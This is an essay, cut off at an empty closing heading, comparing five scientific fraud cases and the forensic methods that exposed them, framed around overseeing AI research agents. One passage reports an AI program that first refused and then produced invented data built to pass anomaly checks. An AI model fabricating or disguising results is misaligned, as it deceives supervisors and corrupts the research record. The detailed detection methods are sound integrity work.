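# How major scientific fraud cases escalated and were exposed, and what they imply for AI research agents

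## The cases and the kinds of evidence about them

Scientific fraud is inventing or altering research data and presenting it as genuine. Five cases from the past quarter of a century are often discussed. Jan Hendrik Schön was a physicist at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telecommunications company Lucent. Diederik Stapel was a social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Hwang Woo-suk, a biologist at Seoul National University, claimed to have cloned human embryos. Francesca Gino, formerly of Harvard Business School, and Dan Ariely, of Duke University, are behavioural scientists who have both published on dishonesty. Stapel confessed, and investigating committees made findings against Schön and Hwang, but Gino denies Harvard's findings against her and Ariely denies fabricating data.

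The cases also matter to people who build or oversee research agents, AI systems that plan, run and write up research over many steps with little human direction. An agent given a question about a training method, for instance, might write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. Its supervisor is then in much the same position as Stapel's co-authors, who received finished data sets from a colleague and did not see for themselves where the numbers came from.

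### Terms

Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them as real. *Dutch 'Lord of the Data' Forged Dozens of Studies* (2011) reports that Stapel claimed to run experiments at schools and universities, but investigators concluded that they never took place. Falsification means changing or omitting real data, materials or procedures so that the record misrepresents the research. Schön admitted replacing part of a measured curve with one computed from a formula because he "felt that a smoother curve would look much better", as quoted in Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002). Whether that counts as falsification or fabrication depends on whether he ever had measurements to replace. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) found in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific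 Misconduct* that he had deleted virtually all his raw data files.

In the United States, the misconduct rule for research supported by the Public Health Service covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but excludes honest error (Report on Research Compliance, 2024). A finding of misconduct also requires that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The rule defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of any of the three, according to the National Law Review. An inquiry can therefore conclude that data are false without finding anyone guilty of misconduct.

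A questionable research practice biases results but falls short of fabrication, such as when a psychologist measures five outcomes and reports only the one that worked. The same researcher can both fabricate data and use questionable practices. The committees that investigated Stapel, chaired by Levelt and others, counted 55 fraudulent papers and also found malpractice short of fraud in most of the publications he co-authored.

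A direct replication repeats an earlier study's procedure as closely as possible to see whether the result recurs. In 2002 Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that students with evenly spaced deadlines did far better at a proofreading task than students with a single final deadline. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, repeated the experiment and found that the deadlines made a negligible difference. A failed replication is weak evidence of fraud on its own, because chance or a different group of participants can also cause one.

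Data forensics means checking the original file for patterns that honest collection would be very unlikely to produce. Participants in the proofreading experiment estimated how many minutes they had spent on each task. People tend to round such estimates, and 85% of the answers in the replication were round numbers. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) reported in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, on their blog Data Colada, that the share in the original file was 11.7%, close to the 10% expected by chance. The three are data sleuths, researchers who examine published work for signs of fabrication, usually from outside the institution concerned.

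A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper. *Psychological Science* retracted the deadlines paper in September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Two other papers by Ariely carry an expression of concern, a milder notice that a paper may be unreliable. Retractions are rare. UA.News' *National Academies call for faster research corrections and retractions*, which summarises a report by the US National Academies, gives a total of more than 5,000 for 2025, a rate of under 0.22% of any single year's papers, and an average wait of almost 2.4 years. Journals also retract papers for honest mistakes, so these figures don't measure fraud.

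### The five cases compared

Comparing how long the cases lasted requires deciding when each began and ended. Exposure here means the first report or analysis that led to an investigation or a retraction, so warnings that nobody acted on don't count. For example, at least two earlier groups of whistleblowers had raised questions about Stapel, and Bell Labs managers knew of problems in Schön's work by the autumn of 2001 but attributed them to sloppiness.

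The starting dates are less firm. *Independent Committee Finds Scientific Misconduct* places the work at issue in Schön's case between 1998 and 2001. For Stapel, Univers' *Levelt* (2012) dates the first publication with confirmed fraud to 2004, but strong suspicions go back to 1996, and counting from then doubles the span. Science News' *Faked Finds* (2006) dates Hwang's two papers to March 2004 and June 2005, and Oransky's *All Hwang human cloning work fraudulent* dates the first doubts to November 2005. EBSCO's *Scientist Is Indicted for Faking His Research on Creating Stem Cells* lists a producer from an investigative television programme among the main figures in the Hwang case. Chavez's *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (2026) reports accusations against Gino in 2021 over at least four studies. The dates for Gino and Ariely are those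 of the papers under challenge and do not indicate who altered any data.

| Case | Field | Affected papers | Years from first affected paper to exposure | First effective exposer | Formal outcome | Response to the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schön | Condensed-matter physics | 1998–2001 | About 4 | Physicists inside and outside Bell Labs who noticed near-identical figures in different papers | Beasley and colleagues found misconduct in 16 of 24 allegations; Bell Labs fired him | Admits mistakes and some substituted data; disputes several findings; maintains that he observed the effects |
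| Stapel | Social psychology | From 2004 (confirmed); from 1996 (suspected) | 7, or 15 with the suspected papers | Three junior researchers | Three committees found fraud in 55 publications; Tilburg suspended him | Admits |
| Hwang | Stem-cell biology | 2004–2005 | Under 2 | The television programme *PD Su-cheop* | University committee found both human cloning papers faked; he resigned and later faced indictment | Admitted a role in manipulating data, according to the committee's spokeswoman |
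| Gino | Behavioural science | 2012–2020 (alleged) | About 9 | Data Colada | Harvard imposed sanctions and revoked her tenure; a judge dismissed her claims against Harvard | Denies |
| Ariely | Behavioural economics | 2002 and 2012 | 24 for the 2002 paper; 9 for the 2012 paper | Data sleuths writing on Data Colada | Journals retracted both papers; no public institutional finding against him | Accepts that the data are unreliable; denies making up the 2012 data; says he cannot explain the 2002 anomalies |

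The quickest exposure among the five cases concerned physical objects. This may not be a coincidence, but five cases are too few to support a rule about timing. Hwang claimed 11 stem cell lines in his 2005 paper, and *Korean cloning studies were fakes* (Parry) reported that his university's committee established that only two of them existed. The deadlines experiment, by contrast, left only a spreadsheet.

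### What each kind of source can show

The main questions about a suspect paper are whether the data are false, who made them false, and whether that person meant to. Few sources answer all three.

An investigating committee can get closest to what happened, because it can question people and demand files. The Bell Labs committee sent questionnaires to every co-author and interviewed Schön. It also recovered the numbers behind his graphs from electronic drafts of his papers, and used them to show that data presented as different measurements were copies of one another. But it could not directly confirm or refute the physics, because the raw files had been deleted and no working devices remained. The Seoul committee had cells to test, and found that the DNA in stem cells remaining from the 2004 experiment did not match the DNA of the embryonic cells described in the paper.

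Committees usually start work knowing that something is wrong, which can make the warning signs look plainer than they were. One response to the Stapel report, Univers' *The Levelt critique of social psychology is “sloppy science”*, accused the committees of this hindsight bias. It argued that reviewers had read the papers as the work of a star scientist with an unblemished reputation, whereas the committees already knew that most of the research was fraudulent. The criticism is fair about blame, but it doesn't affect the findings about the data. Other inquiries never become public. Ariely has said that a confidential investigation at Duke concluded that the 2012 data were false but that he had not knowingly fabricated them. Duke has not confirmed this, according to a student newspaper article excerpted in Instapundit's *I’m Surprised They Didn’t Fire Him for His Discredited Research*.

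Outsiders can do data forensics without such powers, as long as they have the data file. The strength of this method is that anyone can repeat the analysis. Uri Simonsohn and colleagues published their data and code, and showed that the spreadsheet reproduces all nine averages in the main figure of the deadlines paper, which is good reason to think it is the file behind the paper. Forensics seldom establishes who altered the data. The spreadsheet's properties list Ariely as the last person to save it, but Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge that earlier, unaltered versions may have existed. To identify who altered the data, an investigator needs the chain of custody, the record of who held and could change the data at each stage from collection to publication. Ariely (2026) writes in *An Update* that the records he still has are not enough to answer the questions about the 2002 experiments.

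Litigation can make documents and sworn testimony public, but it is easy to read too much into court records because a judge rules on legal claims. In November 2026 Judge Myong Joun dismissed all eight of Gino's claims against Harvard. He wrote that the university's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis", but stressed that he had not determined whether she committed research misconduct. Harvard's counterclaim, which alleges that she gave the university a falsified data set in her defence, is still open.

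Confessions are the only direct source on motive and on how a fraud began, but they tend to be partial. Stapel listed papers that were based on fabricated data, while Schön, with one exception, volunteered nothing until investigators showed him documents. People who confess also have a reason to tell the story in a way that favors them.

Anonymous surveys reach people who have never been caught, but they depend on respondents admitting misconduct, so they probably underestimate the true rate. Laboratory experiments can establish causes because experimenters randomly assign participants to different temptations, but the temptation is usually a small sum of money and the cheating lasts minutes. Some research on dishonesty has also relied on faked data. A 2012 paper by Ariely, Gino and three colleagues reported that people lie less on a form when they sign an honesty declaration at the top.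 Other academics had cited it more than 400 times before sleuths showed that the data in one of its main experiments were faked, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Big Study About Honesty*. None of its five authors disputes the fabrication, as Inside Higher Ed's *Fraudulent Data Raise Questions on Duke Researcher* (2021) noted.

Citation counts measure how much other researchers used a paper and whether they stopped after it was retracted, though a citation may also be a criticism. The counts vary a good deal between databases. Web of Science records nearly 1,000 citations for the deadlines paper, while Google Scholar records more than 2,100.

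An evaluator can put an AI agent in the same situation hundreds of times and compare what it reported with what the computer recorded, which none of the human evidence allows. Such tests don't by themselves show how closely the agent's conduct in a test matches its conduct in ordinary use.

### The selection problem

Researchers can study only the frauds that have been detected. Martin Blume, then editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society, said after the Schön affair that the society's *Physical Review* journals received 6 to 12 accusations of misconduct a year and hardly ever a hint of fabricated data. He added that "we don't know what's not being caught".

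Some fraud cases are missing from the record, and the known ones are not a random sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all fabricators are careless and half are careful, and that scrutiny exposes 20% of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones. Out of 200 fabricators, 20 careless and 2 careful ones would be exposed. Careless fabricators would then make up 91% of the known cases but only half of all fabricators. Schön reused the same curves, and the committee that examined Stapel's data found his fabrications not particularly sophisticated, but such cases don't show that fabricators are generally clumsy.

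Generative AI may make careful fabrication easier. In *How Culture, Incentives, and AI Challenge Scientific Integrity*, Kohane describes asking an AI program to check a data set he had invented. It flagged several anomalies. He then pressed it for a version that would evade detection. It refused at first, then produced one that passed the anomaly checks. This single informal trial shows that AI can help fabricated data pass such checks, but it provides little evidence of how often this would work.

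Fame also distorts the evidence. All five researchers published striking results that other people wanted to use or repeat, and that attention brings scrutiny. Researchers tried to replicate the deadlines paper because it was influential. People have little reason to check an invented result that is modest, expected and dull. The committees that investigated Stapel declined to generalize from his papers to social psychology as a whole.

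The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical of fraud, because the average leaves out frauds that are still hidden. It would have left out the deadlines paper until August 2026. The cases can show that certain things happen, for instance that dozens of co-authors can miss invented data for years. Estimating how often they happen requires surveys and audits of randomly chosen papers.

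## The Bell Labs investigation of Jan Hendrik Schön

Schön's is the earliest of the five cases. He worked on organic (carbon-based) materials, such as plastics and crystals of small molecules, most of which conduct electricity poorly. Between 2000 and early 2002, he and his colleagues reported making transistors, lasers and even superconductors, which carry current without resistance, from these materials.

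### What Schön claimed

Much of this work used the field-effect transistor, a kind of switch. Current runs along the surface of a crystal from one contact to another. A thin insulating layer covers the surface, and a third contact, the gate, sits on top of that layer. A voltage on the gate drives charges of the same sign away from the surface and leaves an excess of the opposite charge there, which can carry current. Changing the gate voltage therefore turns the current up or down.

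Chemists usually add mobile charge to a material by mixing in other substances, a process called doping. Schön claimed to add charge with the gate instead, and to reach states that chemical doping had not. For example, he and his colleagues reported that a modified form of carbon-60, a ball-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms, became superconducting at 117 kelvin (about −156 °C), which Physics World described at the time as more than double the previous record for the material. They also reported superconductivity in polythiophene, a plastic. In October 2001 they announced a transistor whose working part was a single layer of molecules, and three weeks later one that used a single molecule.

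If the results had been real, organic materials might have replaced silicon in electronics, according to Garisto's *September 2002* (2022). Chip makers had increased computing power for decades by shrinking transistors, and a one-molecule transistor would have taken that process about as far as it could go. The paper reporting one was among about five key papers that led the journal *Science* to name nanocircuits the breakthrough of 2001, according to Physics World's *Bell Labs in the spotlight*. "Their program is fantastic," Zachary Fisk of Florida State University told Physics Today that October.

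The superconductivity claims depended on an unusually good insulating layer, because reaching superconductivity took gate voltages so high that current would normally break through the insulator and ruin the device. Schön deposited his aluminium oxide layers on a machine at the University of Konstanz in Germany, where he had done his doctorate. Other laboratories couldn't match the layers or reproduce the results, but for a long time many physicists attributed this to Schön's skill and the purity of his colleagues' crystals.

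### How the duplicates came to light

People inside Bell Labs appear to have been the first to notice the duplicated figures. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reported that researchers there noticed that figures in the two transistor papers from the autumn of 2001 looked very similar, and told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton. Salon's *Big trouble in the world of “Big Physics”* (2002) dates the tip to April 2002 and attributes it to a small group. Neither outlet names them. Sohn told Salon that she and Paul McEuen of Cornell then stayed up late one night comparing Schön's graphs and found the same graphs used for different experiments.

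The first pair of figures showed how two transistors responded to voltage. One transistor used a layer of a particular molecule, and the other used the same molecule diluted with non-conducting ones. When physicists laid one curve over the other, the low-voltage and high-voltage ends matched "down to each supposedly random wiggle", according to Physics Today.

Two transistors of similar design should give curves of similar shape, because the same physics governs both, so that resemblance is not suspicious. Matching noise is more telling. Noise is the random scatter that heat, imperfect contacts and measuring instruments add to each reading, and it differs every time, even when the same person measures the same device twice.

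As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a curve has 30 readings, and noise is equally likely to push each one above or below the smooth trend. The chance that two separate measurements deviate in the same direction at all 30 readings is one in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. A match in the size of each deviation as well would be even rarer. Physicists did suggest experimental artefacts as an explanation. A fault in the apparatus could put the same kink into several curves at the same voltage, but it wouldn't make the random scatter around the kink repeat.

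Identical noise in two curves is almost conclusive evidence that they come from one set of numbers. It doesn't show which of the two experiments, if either, produced those numbers, or whether anyone copied them on purpose. Schön said he had accidentally sent *Science* the wrong graph for the single-molecule paper, and he submitted a correction shortly before the story broke. An innocent mistake was a plausible explanation for a single pair of figures.

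McEuen then found a third match in a February 2000 paper about pentacene, a different material. Only the high-voltage end of this curve matched the other two, and Pennicott reported in *Scientists question Bell Labs reports* (2002) that its scale was five times larger. This is hard to explain as a filing error, because accidentally attaching the wrong file would reproduce the whole graph at its original scale.

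Sohn and McEuen then found two more sets of matching curves, which brought the number of suspect papers to six. Schön was the lead author of all six and the only author they had in common. One match was between two papers that *Science* had published eleven weeks apart, in February and April 2000, with curves that differed only by a factor of two. Any reader who compared them could have noticed the match two years before anyone raised concerns.

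In May 2002 Sohn and McEuen alerted the editors of *Science* and *Nature*, Bell Labs management, Schön himself and Bertram Batlogg, his senior co-author. "I haven't done anything wrong," Schön told *Science*. Bell Labs appointed an investigating committee later that month. The duplicates were a different kind of evidence from the problems that Bell Labs managers had attributed to sloppiness the previous autumn. Anyone with copies of the two papers could check the duplicated noise, whereas a physicist who fails to reproduce a result can always blame the sample or the equipment.

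### The committee and its three classes of evidence

Malcolm Beasley, a Stanford physicist, chaired the five-member committee. It collected allegations until 20 June, by which time they concerned 25 papers and 20 co-authors, and it chose 24 allegations to examine in detail. Bell Labs had no research misconduct policy, which Goodstein (2002), in *In the Matter of J. Hendrik Schon*, found amazing. The committee instead used the federal policy that governs American universities. That policy required a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that misconduct was more likely than not, rather than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

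Beasley and colleagues found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations. They judged six others troubling but without compelling evidence, and saw no clear connection between the remaining two and any publication. The committee thus left a quarter of the allegations unproven even under the lower standard. The allegations it examined covered less than a quarter of Schön's published work, according to MRS Bulletin's *Independent Committee Finds Scientific Misconduct in Investigation of Bell Labs Researcher Hendrik Schön* (2002).

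The committee sorted the allegations into three classes: substitution of data, unrealistic precision, and results that contradict known physics.

Schön had substituted data, presenting the same data as measurements of different materials, devices or conditions. The clearest example is the polythiophene paper, whose main figure had four curves showing the plastic's electrical resistance, each for a different amount of surface charge. The plastic supposedly became a superconductor only at the highest charge.

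According to Physics Today, the committee took the plotted numbers from an early draft and divided the curve for the second-highest charge, which didn't show superconductivity, by 3.96. The result coincided with the superconducting curve at every point except one, which lay below the temperature at which superconductivity was supposed to begin. Schön accepted that the data were invalid but couldn't explain how they had arisen. Beasley and colleagues called this a "clear, unambiguous case of scientific misconduct".

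Where Schön had reused a whole data set under a new label, he said it could have been an honest mistake. The committee replied that repeated mistakes suggested a deeper problem. It considered the reuse of single curves, or pieces of curves, in several figures more serious. A piece of a curve is difficult to reuse by accident, because someone has to cut it out and join it to something else.

Some of Schön's data were unrealistically precise. In an unpublished but widely read manuscript about his insulating layers, he reported the electric field at which each layer failed. Real layers vary, so a chart of their failure points should look uneven unless the experimenter has tested a great many. If a physicist tests 100 layers and expects 10 of them to fall within a certain range, chance will typically put the count off by about 3, or 30%. With 5,000 layers, the expected count is 500 and the typical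 error is about 22, or 4%.

Schön's chart followed a smooth bell curve so closely that he would have needed about 5,000 measurements to produce it. The committee called that degree of precision "virtually unheard of in processing experiments". The curve's shape also raised suspicion because physicists expected the failure points to follow a different distribution.

The carbon-60 data failed a similar test. The committee calculated how steeply the resistance changed from one temperature to the next. This is a sensitive check on noise, because small random errors that are hard to see in a graph make its slope jump about. In Schön's data, the slope followed a strikingly straight line. These carbon-60 results included the "smoother curve" that he admitted computing from a formula.

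Some allegations were that Schön's results contradicted known physics. One concerned how sharply his molecular transistors switched off. In any field-effect transistor at room temperature, the gate voltage has to change by at least about 60 millivolts to cut the current tenfold. This is because the gate works by raising a barrier against moving charges, and some charges have enough thermal energy to get over it, however well the device is designed. In three papers, Schön's transistors appeared to switch off with a far smaller change.

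Schön reported that the gates in his transistors controlled the current better than theory allows for a perfect device, and the transistors' dimensions made this harder to believe. In a standard transistor, the current's path is about ten times as long as the insulator is thick, which keeps the gate close enough to control the flow. In Schön's devices, the insulator was more than ten times thicker than the path was long, so the gate should have had unusually poor control.

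On its own, this sort of evidence is weaker than duplicated noise, because a real discovery can also contradict what physicists expect. Beasley acknowledged this difficulty when the inquiry began, saying his committee would have to separate claims of misconduct from the strong criticism that is normal in science. The switching limit was a good test because it applies to every transistor of this type, whatever its material, so a surprising new material couldn't explain the discrepancy. According to MRS Bulletin, the committee found falsification in this case, and fabrication in the carbon-60 data and in a pair of curves with matching noise that Schön had attributed to two different molecules.

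The committee uncovered more than the physicists who had raised the alarm. McEuen had worked from published graphs, which were enough to show that Schön had reused curves, but he hadn't known that Schön had also invented some of the data. "I was shocked that there was this other layer of stuff," he told Physics Today. Readers couldn't detect data generated from a formula by looking for duplicate curves, and the committee's best evidence of this kind of fabrication came from the numbers behind the graphs and Schön's own admissions.

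### The missing records

The simplest way for Schön to clear himself would have been to produce his original measurements, but he said he had deleted the raw files because his old computer lacked the memory to store them. Beasley and colleagues found that he had not systematically kept proper laboratory records. Goodstein writes that he kept no laboratory notebooks at all. Garisto, drawing on a book by the journalist Eugenie Reich, says that Schön wrote measurements from his first experiments at Bell Labs on scraps of paper and later threw them away.

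The devices were also gone: some had been damaged during measurement or in transit, and Schön had discarded others. The machine in Konstanz no longer made insulating layers of the quality he had reported. With minor exceptions, he had built every device and taken every measurement alone, so the committee had no witness to any of the most significant results.

Each of these losses has an ordinary explanation, since researchers do run out of disk space and delicate devices break. Poor record-keeping alone would have shown only that Schön was careless, and the committee based its findings of misconduct on the altered data. It left other laboratories to settle whether the physical claims were true by trying to reproduce them.

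The inquiry succeeded because processed versions of some of the numbers survived in drafts and presentations, where the software had stored them along with the graphs. Bell Labs later adopted a policy requiring researchers to strike out changes in their computer files and archive the files.

### Schön's reply

Bell Labs announced the findings on 25 September 2002, about five months after the tip to Sohn. *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct* (Durrani, 2002) reported Schön's dismissal the same day. The committee cleared all his co-authors of misconduct.

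In a written response attached to the report, Schön apologized for his mistakes but insisted that he had seen the effects himself, including superconductivity and the switching of single-layer transistors. He wrote that he was convinced they were real, "although I could not prove this to the investigation committee", and predicted that others would reproduce them. Garisto quotes Beasley recalling, twenty years later, that Schön defended the altered curves by saying, "I made those changes to make it more beautiful".

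The reply is consistent with a pattern Goodstein had noticed in earlier cases. He argued that scientists who fake data generally believe they already know the right answer and want to skip the work of demonstrating it properly. That may describe Schön, but the only direct evidence of what he believed is his own word, and he had an obvious interest in appearing mistaken rather than dishonest. Whether he was sincere also made little difference to the findings. A curve calculated from a formula looks the same whether or not the effect exists, so his readers could not have used it to judge whether the effect was real.

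## The three-university investigation of Diederik Stapel

The Bell Labs committee examined only specific allegations, but Stapel's investigators went through all 137 papers and book chapters he had published between 1994 and 2011, including many that nobody had questioned. They knew of no earlier fraud investigation that had done this. They wanted to stop other psychologists from wasting time and money repeating or building on invented results.

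Stapel had worked at three Dutch universities. He was a doctoral student and junior researcher in Amsterdam in the 1990s, then a professor in Groningen from 2000 and in Tilburg from 2006, where he became dean of his faculty in 2010. Each university appointed its own committee in September or October 2011. Willem Levelt, a psycholinguist, chaired Tilburg's committee and coordinated the work of all three, while Ed Noort chaired Groningen's and Pieter Drenth chaired Amsterdam's. The committees' joint report, *Falende wetenschap* (2012), published in English as *Flawed science*, is the fullest account of the case.

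### How the committees reached their verdicts

Each committee examined the papers from Stapel's years at its university, any doctoral theses he supervised there, and the articles based on those theses. The committees asked his co-authors for data files, questionnaires and emails. They also interviewed doctoral students, colleagues, administrators and the researchers who had reported him. Six statisticians re-ran the published analyses where data files survived, and looked for anomalies.

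Noort's committee sent a questionnaire to all 35 co-authors from the Groningen period, according to the interim report, *Interim-rapportage inzake door Prof. Dr. D.A. Stapel gemaakte inbreuk op wetenschappelijke integriteit* (2011). The committee asked who had collected the raw data, whether the co-author had seen the data and whether the data still existed. The answers helped establish the chain of custody for each paper. The chain of custody mattered more here than in Schön's case, because Schön had taken nearly all his measurements alone.

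In September 2011, after confessing, Stapel gave the investigators a list of papers he remembered basing on invented data. But he warned that he might be mistaken, partly because of his poor health, and he couldn't remember how some of the papers had come about. The committees therefore checked both the papers he called fraudulent and those he called sound, and found fraud in some he had not at first identified.

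The committees defined fraud as inventing, altering or adding to data; inventing or altering the results of an analysis; or misdescribing a crucial part of an experiment. They considered a whole paper fraudulent if it included even one such experiment. They considered a theoretical paper fraudulent if its main conclusions rested on fraudulent studies. They did not count questionable research practices, such as dropping inconvenient participants, as fraud.

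They also set a higher standard of proof than the Bell Labs committee, calling a paper fraudulent only if they saw no reasonable doubt.

The surviving records determined how easily the committees could meet this standard. Levelt's committee obtained data files for 38 of the 46 experimental articles it examined, but completed questionnaires for only two. Noort's committee obtained files for 29 of 45 articles, and Drenth's for none of its 32. Univers reported that researchers were supposed to keep data for five years, but that Stapel rarely did. He once told a doctoral student to throw away boxes of completed questionnaires. When she objected that she had to keep them for five years, he replied that anyone who wanted to commit fraud would manage it anyway.

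Drenth's committee had no data, so it worked from the numbers printed in the papers. It rated the signs of fraud in each paper as none, negligible, slight, fairly strong or strong, and reported "evidence of fraud" for the top two grades. Noort's committee did the same for 17 articles for which no data or other research material remained, but reported evidence of fraud only when the signs were strong.

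Neither committee counted these papers as established fraud. Drenth's committee explained that a high statistical probability was not legal proof, particularly since Stapel did not admit to committing fraud in that period. He called his methods in Amsterdam "grey", and said through his lawyer that he remembered no fraud there.

This caution was justified. Quietly dropping unwelcome results, like inventing data, produces effects that are too large and repeated experiments that are too alike, so it is often impossible to tell from the published averages which happened.

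### How Stapel supplied the data

In the most common form of the fraud at Tilburg, much of the study was real. Stapel worked with a partner, usually a master's student, doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher but sometimes a senior colleague, to develop a theory and design an experiment to test it. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees credited him with wide knowledge of the literature and considerable skill at this stage.

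The partner then prepared the materials in the quantities needed, including questionnaires, instructions for the people running the sessions, pictures, and sweets to reward the participants. Stapel often also asked the partner for a table of the results they expected for each hypothesis.

From then on he worked alone. He claimed to have excellent contacts at many schools, which were always willing to run studies for him personally. Paid assistants supposedly helped collect the answers and enter them into a computer. He said the schools cooperated because he gave talks there and sometimes donated computers and projectors.

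No such sessions took place. Stapel loaded the questionnaires and other materials into his car and dumped them in a rubbish container. He then made up a data file at his computer, working from a blank questionnaire. A few weeks later he gave the partner the complete file, or sometimes just tables of averages and test results, and the partner could start writing the paper.

The partner had done so much real work on the study that the missing part was easy to overlook. Stapel would also have known from the table of expected results what the invented data needed to show. The weak point in his story was that the assistants dealt only with him. A partner had nobody else to ask how a session had gone, and no completed questionnaires to compare with the file.

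Stapel varied his account of where data came from to suit the listener. When a colleague described a study in progress, he might say he had an old, unused data set that fit it perfectly. In Groningen he sometimes said that data had come from the laboratory in Tilburg, and in Tilburg he said that data had come from Groningen. He also invented whole studies by himself, including one at a railway station. He never shared the data file for that study with the co-author who helped write the paper.

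The committees reconstructed this procedure largely from interviews and documents. Stapel told Levelt's committee what he had done with the materials, but declined to explain exactly how he made up the numbers because he found it difficult to talk about. He said he had no system and changed things quickly because he didn't really want to know himself. He also rejected the committees' picture of him as a manipulator.

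### Altering real data in Groningen

In Groningen, Stapel more often altered data that real people had provided. Doctoral students there frequently ran their own experiments, and he offered them a student assistant to type in the answers. The assistant sent the file to him, and in some cases he changed the numbers before passing it on to the doctoral student. By then, the student had already had to state what results to expect. The students considered the help a luxury because it saved them so much time.

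At least once, Stapel altered a data file after a student had already worked with it. After a journal commented on a paper, he took back the original data for further analysis and returned the file with about ten extra observations. The data now supported all the hypotheses.

Altering data left better evidence than inventing a study. The committees obtained the files both as the assistants had entered them and as the doctoral students had received them, so they could see the changes directly, without a statistical argument about how likely the results were. An invented study leaves no earlier version to compare, so investigators have to show that nobody ran it or that its numbers could not have come from real participants.

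Stapel's fraud in Groningen and Tilburg differed only in emphasis. He also invented data in Groningen, and Levelt's committee found a Tilburg study that someone had really carried out. Stapel received the raw data from that study, and a few weeks later the doctoral student received a table of improved results.

### What the committees found

The committees established fraud in 55 publications and found strong evidence of it in ten more. Ten doctoral theses that Stapel had supervised also contained fraudulent data in at least one chapter.

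| Committee | Main period | Publications examined | Experimental articles with surviving data files | Fraud established | Evidence of fraud | Theses with fraudulent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drenth (Amsterdam) | 1994–1999 | 32 | 0 of 32 | 0 | 7 | He supervised none |
| Noort (Groningen) | 2000–2006 | 51 | 29 of 45 | 21 | 3 | 7 of 13 |
| Levelt (Tilburg) | 2007–2011 | 54 | 38 of 46 | 34 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
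| Total | 1994–2011 | 137 | 67 of 123 | 55 | 10 | 10 of 18 |

The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) puts the number of older papers with signs of fraud at 11. The final report names ten, and Levelt and the other two chairs repeated that figure in a later letter.

Drenth's committee established fraud in none of the papers it examined, Noort's in 41% and Levelt's in 63%. Part of this increase must reflect better records, since a committee with no data files had little chance of proving fraud beyond reasonable doubt. Stapel may have committed more fraud in the early years than anyone can now establish.

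The rows also don't match exactly where Stapel was working. Noort's committee covered articles from theses that his students completed in Groningen after he had left, and some of these articles were published as late as 2011. Of the 55 fraudulent publications, 47 appeared in 2007 or later or were still awaiting publication.

Not all 55 publications report invented experiments. Some are theoretical articles that relied on Stapel's fraudulent studies. A 2011 paper on debt among adolescents used data that students had collected. It said that a neighbour had rated each participant's attractiveness and that teachers had supplied the school grades, but the research materials showed that the participants had rated themselves and recalled their own grades. The paper also overstated how consistently two of its scales had measured attitudes.

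Examining every publication greatly increased the total. When the interim report appeared in October 2011, the University of Groningen's *Diederik Stapel Report* put the number of journal articles with fictitious data at 30 or more. Stapel's widely reported 2011 paper in *Science* claimed that untidy surroundings encourage discrimination. Scientific American noted early on that the investigators had not identified it as fraudulent, but the final report lists it among the 55.

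### Statistical signs of fabrication

Many of Stapel's effects were implausibly large. Psychologists often measure an effect by the share of the variation in scores that depends on which group people were in. Even when a treatment works, people in the same group usually differ a good deal, so this share tends to be modest.

To get a baseline, master's students in Tilburg collected results from several issues of two journals in which Stapel had often published. Group membership accounted for 22% of the variation on average, and for less than 35% in four out of five cases. In several of Stapel's papers, it accounted for 85% or even 95%.

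To see what 95% involves, suppose participants answer on a scale from 1 to 7. In one group, half choose 6 and half choose 7. In the other group, half choose 1 and half choose 2. Group membership then accounts for 96% of the variation, and even the closest answers from the two groups are four points apart. The committees considered results like this very unlikely in a normal study.

If anything, the comparison made Stapel's effects look less unusual than they were. Journals tend to publish striking results, and the average effect in the students' sample was somewhat larger than the averages in earlier reviews of psychological research. Even so, a large effect was only a reason to look more closely, because some treatments do have strong effects.

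Another sign of fraud was that some answers that should have been related weren't. A questionnaire often has several items that measure the same thing, such as three questions about mood, and a cheerful person should score high on all three. In a 2010 paper, Levelt's committee found sets of three items with almost no correlation between them, or even a negative one. It concluded that this would be expected if someone had made up the averages first and then filled in individual answers to match. The committee did not list an admission by Stapel among its grounds for calling this paper fraudulent.

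The same paper had a problem with its manipulation check, a measure of whether a treatment did what the researchers intended. Suppose an experimenter frightens half the participants and predicts that fear will make them judge other people more harshly. The treatment should affect fear more strongly than harshness, because not all frightened people become harsher. In Stapel's paper, the treatment had a much larger effect on the outcome than on the check. Someone who invents each measure separately can easily make this mistake.

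Fabricated results can also show too little random variation. In one paper, Stapel predicted no difference between an experimental and a control group in 24 tests, and reported an F value below 1 for each. F compares the difference between groups with the difference that chance alone would typically produce. If two large groups don't really differ, F falls below 1 about 68% of the time. The probability of this happening in all 24 tests, if they are independent, is 0.68²⁴, or roughly one in 10,000. This calculation is simplified, but the committees used the details in the article and judged the probability to be impossibly small.

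The most persuasive sign was copying. Stapel's data files usually looked normal when the rows were in order of participant number, but when the statisticians sorted the rows by score, they could see copied answers. In some cases they ran simulations to estimate how unlikely so many identical answers would be in genuine data.

Readers could detect some of the copying from the published paper alone, as they could with Schön's repeated noise. In the main table of a 2008 paper in *Psychological Science*, 15 of the 32 cells had the same average and spread as another cell. One match might occur by chance, especially in a small experiment, but that many would be very unlikely.

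When the description of an experiment didn't match its materials or data, the committees asked the co-authors for an explanation rather than assuming fraud. In most cases they found either a good reason or carelessness. They also recognized that their methods for detecting fabrication worked because Stapel had filled in his data files so simply. They expected future fabricators to use the simulation tools in standard statistical software to produce more realistic data, so they recommended that researchers also store their original data in a form that nobody could change.

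### Suspension, admission and sanctions

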